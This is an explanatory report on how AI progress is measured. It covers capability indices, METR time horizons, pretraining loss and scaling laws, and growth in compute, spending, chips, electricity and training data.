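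In an early version of the index, for example, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was possibly double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people had found the later step less impressive. The researchers who built the index suggested that people had got used to the gains because so many models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the data on older models were too sparse. Lewis thinks the sizes of these improvements result largely from the formula, in which case there is no discrepancy to explain.

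Even a perfect interval scale for benchmark questions wouldn't settle whether progress is linear or exponential, because people care about more than how well a model answers those questions. Pretraining loss has a natural unit but the same weakness. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, which has some connection with intelligence, though someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as intelligent.

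### Six percentage points and one doubling

METR's own data show how one record can be both linear and exponential. Lewis found that each additional six percentage points of METR's tasks that a model completes correspond to about one doubling of its time horizon. Suppose that a model completes 40% of the tasks and has a horizon of one hour, and that each new generation completes another 6%. (The starting point is made up.)

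| Generation | Tasks completed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 46% | 2 hours |
| 2 | 52% | 4 hours |
| 3 | 58% | 8 hours |
| 4 | 64% | 16 hours |

The middle column is linear and the right-hand column is exponential, but both describe the same successes and failures.

The relation holds because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of their length. There are about as many tasks between one and two hours long as between two and four, so each doubling of the horizon adds roughly the same number of successes. At six percentage points per doubling, about 17 doublings cover the whole set. That is the span from one second to 36 hours, which is close to the range of METR's tasks.

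Lewis suggests that task length may be growing exponentially because the time a person needs for a problem grows exponentially as it gets harder for them. A less able person therefore needs several times as long as an expert. METR's contractors, for example, took several times as long as the maintainers of its code. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, an AI that improves by equal steps of difficulty will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

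Treating the horizon itself as the amount of capability leads to the odd conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so the gain of 426 minutes was larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above trend and its horizon was very uncertain, but the same problem arises with any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth combined.

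This is a good argument against treating capability as proportional to task length. It doesn't refute the claim that task length is growing exponentially, and METR's trend line depends only on that claim. Lewis also accepts that time could be a sensible unit for economic usefulness, because employers pay for labour by the hour. For someone deciding when to hand week-long projects to AI, the length of tasks it can complete matters more than whether an hour is a natural unit of intelligence.

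### Rival explanations for the 2024 acceleration

The speed-up around 2024 may also be partly due to changes in the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models do best.

A made-up example shows how this could produce an acceleration. Suppose that models steadily gain 5 points a year in general knowledge and 15 in reasoning. An index weighted 80% on knowledge and 20% on reasoning rises by 7 points a year. If new benchmarks reverse the weights, it rises by 13 points a year, nearly twice as fast, without any change in the models' progress.

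Lewis finds some signs of such a shift. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that pulls the slopes closer together. We would expect steeper slopes if the newer tests more closely matched the skills in which models were improving. Steeper slopes don't raise ECI scores by themselves, because the index estimates and accounts for them.

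METR's tasks might contain a similar distortion. The shortest quarter or so are mainly single actions, while most of the rest require many steps. Small differences in reliability per step compound over many steps, so steady improvement per step would look faster once models had mastered the single actions and moved on to longer tasks. On METR's chart, progress does speed up after models complete about a quarter of the tasks.

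Because METR fits one logistic curve to both kinds of task, a model can also get a shorter estimated horizon by doing better on short tasks. Lewis changed the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every short task it had failed, and its estimated 50% horizon fell by about a quarter. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, so it passes through 50% at a shorter task length.

If Lewis is right, the ECI and METR's horizons do not independently confirm an acceleration, because both shift from tests that involve little reasoning to tests that involve a lot at around the time reasoning models arrived. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, has no such shift and showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's explanation, that developers had not trained models for WeirdML's conditions, also predicts this result, so WeirdML does not help much in choosing between the two explanations.

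Epoch AI's published scores give another reason to doubt that reasoning models explain all of the acceleration. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by less than one point between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year, to GPT-4.5's 138. Progress in non-reasoning models therefore also seems to have sped up in 2024, which Epoch AI's average of 6 points a year hides. New tests could explain this, but so could better training. The early scores are also too uncertain to rely on heavily, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130.

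Lewis calls the evidence for the measurement explanation "far from conclusive". The slopes may have become steeper, and the index may have correctly accounted for this. Older benchmarks may have shallow slopes because most of the models tested on them scored near the top, where scores hardly vary. Lewis did not recalculate the index using only older or only newer benchmarks, reasoning that the smaller data set could hide a real acceleration. Both explanations may be partly true, and the existing data can't show how much each contributed.

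### Claims that don't depend on the units

Lewis's argument does little to undermine rankings. A model that scores higher across many benchmarks is probably more capable, even if nobody can say by how much. The order of closely ranked models still depends on the mix of tests. Very large gaps are also meaningful, because no reasonable scale would make the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 smaller than the gap between two versions released a few weeks apart.

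Forecasts of a single measure can also be tested without knowing what a point of capability is. If the record keeps rising by 14 points a year from 174, it will reach 188 in November 2027. Under the formula, the expected WeirdML score would then rise from about 91% to 97%, which can be checked. Epoch AI's main finding, that two lines predicted later ECI scores better than one, also holds whatever those scores mean.

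Claims that capability itself now grows two or three times as fast as before 2024, or has doubled since some earlier model, are much harder to defend. The contrast between the ECI's straight line and the steep curve of METR's time horizons also isn't evidence of slow or fast progress, because changing the scale of the axis turns one shape into the other.

Epoch AI concedes that ECI values mean nothing in isolation, and that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. But it maintains that a steeper trend in the index indicates faster progress. That is reasonable if the benchmarks measure the same mixture of skills throughout, an assumption Lewis disputes. According to Epoch AI, the researchers behind the method, some of them at Google DeepMind, call it "just an early attempt" at joining benchmarks together.

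Early thermometers had a comparable problem, since mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently and so give slightly different temperature scales. Physicists resolved it by improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis thinks AI researchers might eventually do the same, but that their task is harder because their measures show entirely different shapes of progress. For now, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, since people care about money and jobs directly. But even these show different trends, as the revenue of AI companies has grown roughly exponentially while any effect on employment is still hard to detect.

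## Training loss and scaling laws

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Unlike the Epoch Capabilities Index, it has a natural unit, and since 2020 researchers have had formulas for how it changes with compute. The argument that AI gains little from each increase in computing power is based on these formulas. But OpenAI published its own loss figures in November 2026, and they showed one of the sharpest accelerations in any measure of AI.

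### How to calculate loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the calculation. Look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results over the whole text:

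L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model gives probabilities of 90%, 50% and 25% to three correct tokens. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.39. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is their average, 0.73. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 2.1, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token takes fewer bits to store when a model assigns it a higher probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, bases an account of modern AI on this link. He thinks a model's intelligence comes mainly from training a compressor on a huge body of data, and that most other methods only make use of that intelligence.

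### The power law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss falls smoothly as a power of compute. A general form of the law is

L − E = kC^(−α)

where C is compute, k is a constant and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, since nobody can predict with certainty which word a writer will choose. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss falls. The 2020 paper put it at about 0.05 and assumed that E was zero. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%.

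Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They separated the effects of the number of adjustable connections in the network, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69 for their text. For a tenfold increase in compute, the 2020 paper had recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many connections as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on more than four times as much text with about the same compute. By their formula, the removable loss was 0.30 for Gopher and 0.25 for Chinchilla, so dividing the compute differently between size and text reduced the removable loss by nearly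 a fifth.

Their formula implies a compute exponent of about 0.15 when compute is split optimally between model size and training text. The table shows how much removable loss is left under each exponent.

| Compute | Removable loss left, exponent 0.05 | Removable loss left, exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 71% |
| 100 times | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 35% |
| 10,000 times | 63% | 25% |
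| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 13% |

Halving the removable loss takes about a million times as much compute with the smaller exponent and about a hundred times as much with the larger. Either way, a developer has to keep multiplying compute to get modest, slowly shrinking improvements. The view that exponential inputs produce roughly linear progress rests on this argument, which would be hard to rebut if loss were a good measure of capability.

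### Large changes from small drops in loss

The usual reply is that loss averages over all tokens, most of which hardly matter. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem is 1,000 tokens long, and ten of those tokens decide whether it is right. If a model's chance of getting each of the ten right rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, its average loss falls by only 0.006, but its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 35%.

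Chinchilla's loss, calculated from the formula, was about 0.06 lower than Gopher's. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 67.5%, more than seven percentage points higher than Gopher's.

The reply shows that a small drop in loss can matter, but not that any particular drop will. A model could lower its average loss by the same 0.006 by guessing programmers' variable names slightly better, without solving any more problems. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. In a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

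### OpenAI's loss since 2022

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. All were base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training, and OpenAI tested them on the same held-out code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left out an unreleased OpenAI model that also appears on the chart.

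OpenAI's models would take 11 months to reduce their loss from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, and about seven weeks at the new one. The new rate can't last very long. A loss of 0.70 that fell by 0.156 a year would reach zero in four and a half years, and it must stop falling sooner because part of the code is unpredictable. Nobody has published an estimate of the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code, so it is unclear what share of the removable loss each drop represents.

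The slow period includes some of the best-known advances in AI. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and fell a long way by GPT-6.2. The one exception in the slow period was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5 in 2026. The ratio between the two slopes therefore depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report by the Swedish technology news site Techkoll.

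OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis, but a scaling law relates loss to compute. Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training compute. If a model's loss is 0.80 and has no floor, lowering it by 0.156 would take about 77 times the compute with an exponent of 0.05, but only about four times with an exponent of 0.15. Without the compute figures, we can't tell how much of the faster fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods or data.

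### Whether the acceleration is real

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. The small size matters less for comparing models, because every model is tested on the same files and an unusually hard file raises the loss of them all. The greater danger is that the files are unrepresentative. If newer models were trained on more code similar to these files, they would improve on them faster than on text in general.

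Ord raised this objection too, and Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against it. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. Models that did well on one kind of text also tended to do well on the others, and the choice of text made little difference to Ivanov's main result. But Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models or use OpenAI's code, so those models could still have a special advantage on that codebase.

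Another possible source of error is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has a total loss of 100. Its loss per token is 0.80 if it is cut into 125 tokens and 1.00 if it is cut into 100 longer ones, though the model predicts the passage equally well. If the new tokenizer produced longer tokens, GPT-4o would look worse than it was and the slope up to 2026 would look too shallow. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change can't explain why the curve bends in 2026.

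A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, an OpenAI model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, OpenAI had two years of accumulated ideas and a large stock of unused compute to apply in quick succession. There was time to do this, since GPT-6.2 came about five or six months after Spud and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

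METR's two lines imply that loss fell by roughly 0.07 to 0.09 between GPT-3.5 and February 2026, and by another 0.12 in the nine months after that. Averaged over the whole period, loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year. If the recent fall was mostly OpenAI catching up on delayed progress, this average is a better guide to the future than 0.156 a year, and the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. If AI has permanently sped up research on pretraining, the curve should stay steep. Nine months of results are too few to tell which is true, although the unreleased model on OpenAI's chart has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, which suggests that the steep fall had not yet ended.

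### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's results are a useful comparison because a problem peculiar to OpenAI should not appear in them. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. This fits gw's account reasonably well, because a company that never stalled would have no backlog to clear, so its rate of improvement should change less. But a stall at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to be falling faster, so some of the acceleration may be common to both companies.

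The levels of the two curves are not comparable. The companies used different test sets, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic cuts text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Researchers can correct for the tokenizer by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, but they would still have to test both companies' models on the same text.

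### Why loss and capability can part ways

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, since it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As a measure of capability it is incomplete, because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains on measures such as the ECI and almost no change in loss. (Kaplan was replying to a proposal by Pachocki to use loss as a limit on AI development.)

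A model could have infinite loss on some text and still be highly capable. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model never produces the letter Z. It gives that letter a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one.

Real results from two OpenAI models illustrate the same point. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica doesn't name the index, but the scores are close to those on the ECI, where Epoch AI has listed o3 at 147. On the ECI's scale, a 22-point gain would multiply a model's odds of success by about 6 on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, and by about 100 on one as steep as ARC-AGI's. OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart, but a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and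 a half years at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for non-reasoning models.

Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The comparison can't isolate its effect, because o3 also uses far more compute on each answer. The two are hard to separate in any case, since a model has to learn to use long chains of intermediate steps well before extra steps help much.

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without any change in loss, using the ECI scores of 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its release date and its base model's loss. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about 52% as fast as the best score among downloadable models, which rose by 13.3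 points a year.

The 6.9 points a year covers everything other than loss that changed over time, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other work after pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. OpenAI's record suggests that the share of gains that comes from lower loss varies a lot from period to period, since nearly all of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came without a change in loss.

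### The missing break in the capability indices

If lower loss makes models more capable, the sudden improvement in 2026 should appear in other measures, but so far it has not. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in its trend at that time.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested an explanation on 5 December. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. Improving the second ability can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost the same, and the balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. On this account, the index could rise steadily while a period of rapid progress in reasoning with flat loss gave way to one of falling loss with slower progress in reasoning.

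METR presents this as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note. It resembles the proposal by Ge and colleagues that growth stays smooth because one technique takes over as another levels off. But we would also expect no break if Ord is right and the faster fall in loss is partly an artefact. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by testing the same base models on other held-out text and separately measuring how much each finished model gains from being allowed to write more tokens.

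### How gains from reinforcement learning scale

No scaling law for reinforcement learning is as well established as the one for pretraining. In its announcement of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reported that more compute improved performance in large-scale reinforcement learning, the same trend as in pretraining. It had increased both the compute for this stage of training and the amount of reasoning per answer by a factor of ten, and still saw clear gains. The announcement gives no exponent for the trend, and because both quantities rose together, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

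Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study this relation more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). They found that a model's success rate follows an S-curve as compute rises, and that they could predict the rest of a long training run from its early part. Some choices of method raised the curve's ceiling, while many others only changed how quickly the model approached it. The curve describes one model learning one set of problems. When progress slows, a developer can move to harder problems or a better base model.

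The user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), noticed that the acceleration in the ECI around 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. nostalgebraist suggests that each company sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with its research, but OpenAI sped up by about as much in 2024, when agents were too weak to provide such help. The data on individual companies are sparse, so nostalgebraist's explanation is only plausible.

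If nostalgebraist is right, part of the recent speed may be a one-time gain. Suppose a developer starts by spending 1% as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Two tenfold increases in reinforcement learning would make the two equal while only about doubling total compute. A third tenfold increase would multiply the total by more than five. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute.

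## Growth in computing power, spending and data

A scaling law relates a model's performance to its compute, but the rate of progress also depends on how quickly developers can get more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. For AI models in general, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because most of it comes from increased spending.

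### Growth rates in 2026

Compute, money and electricity are all growing exponentially, but at very different rates. The estimates in this table are Epoch AI's.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training the leading language models | 5 times | 5 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times | 7 months |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 times | 7 months |
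| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Capital spending of five large technology companies | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49 times | 21 months |
| Cash that the five companies' operations bring in | 1.23 times | 40 months |

Capital spending is money for buildings, chips and other long-lasting equipment. Epoch AI took the figures for spending and cash from the filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Oracle, up to early 2026. Spending has since grown a little faster. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the first four of these companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

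Chip sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, when the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in a year. Epoch AI saw signs of a further slowdown in 2026, but they were not statistically significant and may have reflected a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia's next results fit a lull. Data-centre revenue for the quarter rose 110% in a year to $107.6 billion, and the new generation brought in $20 billion, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

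### More money and better chips

Growth in compute is roughly growth in spending multiplied by growth in computing power per dollar. For the leading training runs, spending grew by a factor of 3.5 and computing power per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth. Because the factors multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and better chips for one quarter.

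Better chips account for a larger share of growth across the industry as a whole, a little over two fifths. Multiplying the 1.7-fold growth in capital spending by the 1.49-fold growth in computing power per dollar gives 2.5, which matches the growth in chip sales. Both calculations are approximate because the rates cover different periods, some capital spending has nothing to do with AI, and computing power per dollar improves in spurts. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

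Some of the extra money paid to run the same chips for longer. The length of training runs has grown about 1.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and could reach a full year by around 2029. Runs much longer than that are unlikely. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

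The leading developers' computing power has also grown faster than the industry's because they have taken a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If the two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, a share of 20% becomes about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than world chip production.

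### How long spending can keep growing

Spending on AI can grow faster than the economy only by taking up a larger share of it, and that share cannot rise forever. Epoch AI put global capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If that spending kept growing by 70% a year while the world economy grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, it would equal all of world output in about ten years.

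| Year | Capital spending on AI | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 1.0% |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 1.6% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 2.6% |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 4.2% |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 6.9% |
| 2031 | $14.2 trillion | 11.1% |

If spending on AI equipment never exceeds 5% of world output, it can keep growing at its present rate for about three more years, until the end of 2029. The 5% ceiling is arbitrary, but doubling it to 10% would add only 17 months.

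Growth may slow well before then, because the largest investors are running short of spare cash. Epoch AI calculated in June that the five companies' capital spending would overtake the cash from their operations around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in, according to Fitzgerald. Stock analysts expect spending to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion until 2030, according to the consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If spending grew 70% a year instead, it would reach $6.5 trillion by 2030. The analysts could be too cautious, since the companies' own plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion in October, and the companies expect to spend more in 2027.

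### After the ceiling

Once AI's share of the economy stops rising, compute can grow only as fast as economic growth and chip improvement allow. If the economy grows by 3% a year after inflation and computing power per dollar by 49%, compute grows about 1.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take more than five years, compared with 17 months now. If every tenfold increase brings the same gain in capability, the part of AI progress that depends on compute would slow to about a quarter of its present speed. If computing power per dollar instead grew by 30% a year, which Epoch AI gives as the historical rate, a tenfold increase would take about eight years.

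Even that would be unusual for a mature technology. Many technologies grow exponentially while people are adopting them, then slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. AI improves when it gets more compute, and the price of compute falls much faster than the economy grows, a trend often called Moore's law. AI could therefore keep improving through the 2030s even if spending on it doesn't rise as a share of the world economy. Even flat spending would increase the total stock of compute for some years, because new chips add to those already running, and Google expects its servers to last six years.

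A common argument is that better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute. Between the end of 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold, from about $9 billion to over $47 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how the company obtained equipment that it could not have bought with its own cash. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom covers most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt. The remaining $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. About $15 billion in other loans pays for data centres, with Google backing part of the rent.

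Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading developers. The Information disagrees, and says capital has become the main bottleneck in its introduction to a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies have to finance computing power before they can rent it out, so they may face a tighter limit than a developer backed by Google and Broadcom.

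Loans let Anthropic spend future revenue early, but it still has to earn that revenue, and the size of the economy still limits spending. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require total spending to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even with better chips. Starting from 1% of world output, spending would pass the 5% ceiling in less than two years. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Loans therefore only delay the slowdown unless AI raises output very quickly.

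### Chips, power and text

Chips and finished data centres are currently the tightest physical limits. Microsoft told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply and that capacity it was renting from others had arrived late (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). By May, the price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% within the year.

Memory is a large part of the problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, this memory makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. Three companies supply most of the world's memory chips, and the shortage lets them raise prices, according to a note from the investment bank Jefferies summarised in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain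 Power* (2026). But supply does respond to demand. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Electricity affects where and when companies can build, but it has not yet visibly slowed overall growth. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues studied 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that the power needs of the leading ones had doubled every year since 2019. The record power capacity for a single site now doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and AI as a whole draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State. The computing power of the largest site grows faster than its power capacity, which implies about 1.4 times as much computing per watt each year. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, and land with a large grid connection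 is scarce. Anthropic's project uses five sites partly so that several developers can build at once.

Human-written text is also finite. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers will have used them all sometime between 2026 and 2032. Under the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues, training text should grow with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute would mean using about 2.2 times as much text each year. At that rate, a hypothetical developer who trained on 30 trillion tokens this year would need all 300 trillion in less than three years.

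The steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 suggests that the supply of text is not yet limiting progress, though OpenAI measured that loss only on code. Developers can also reuse text, select better text or train on model-written text. Reinforcement learning further reduces the dependence on human writing because the model learns from its own attempts, but this method needs a supply of problems whose answers can be checked.

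### The one-off gain from reinforcement learning

Moving compute into reinforcement learning let developers improve their models faster without increasing total compute any faster than before. *METR Time Horizons* provides a way to estimate the gain. If task length doubles every three and a half months for two years, it doubles almost seven times, compared with between three and four times at the older rate of one doubling every seven months. Task length ends up about ten times what it would have been at the older rate, which is equivalent to roughly two extra years of progress at that rate.

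The forum post predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027 and that AI will keep this lead afterwards. It also predicts that growth in total compute will slow after 2030, when further increases would cost trillions of dollars. The two slowdowns would have different causes.

### The cost of long tasks

Running a model on a long task takes far more compute than answering a short question. To produce each new token, the model reads a stored record of the text so far, including instructions, files and its own earlier steps. A longer record takes up more memory per user, so a chip can serve fewer users at once.

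Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens a second the world's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The estimate is 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of a coding agent, and 500 million with 128,000. Each token of output therefore takes up about 40 times as much of the chips' capacity with the longest input as with the shortest.

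Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run such a model grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year. The comparison is rough, because the demand figures mix small, cheap models with large ones. Capacity for agents has also grown faster than raw computing power, though still less than half as fast as token use. Epoch AI's newer index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, puts that growth at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power.

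Better chips and software make each token cheaper, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has risen faster than prices have fallen, so total spending keeps climbing. Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly use up to $300 worth of tokens a day, or $75,000 over 250 working days. At that price, hiring a person may still be cheaper in many countries, even for tasks AI can complete.

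Chips that are running agents for customers cannot be used for training, but the customers' payments help buy more chips. Epoch AI expects developers to reserve their largest models for the most valuable work, such as programming, and to serve everyday users with smaller ones. It estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models. For comparison, the world has about 30 million software engineers.

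## Experiments that separate algorithms, data and scale

Developers can also get better models from the same compute by redesigning the network, adjusting the training procedure and choosing better text. People usually call this algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better data. It is much harder to measure than spending or chip sales, and estimates of its speed range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

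### How to measure compute efficiency

A recipe is everything about how developers train a model except the amount of compute. A newer recipe's gain in compute efficiency is the compute the older recipe needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the compute the newer one needs. If the older recipe needs 10²² FLOP and the newer one needs half that, the gain is twofold.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer measures such gains. Reflection AI trains a series of increasingly large models with its current recipe and fits the scaling law L = E + kC^(−α) to their losses. It then trains models of the same sizes with a proposed change. If a changed model reaches loss L with compute C, the gain is

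gain = (1/C) × (k/(L − E))^(1/α)

The second factor is the compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. Cutting the removable loss by 10% is equivalent to doubling the compute if the scaling exponent is 0.15, and to multiplying it by eight if the exponent is 0.05.

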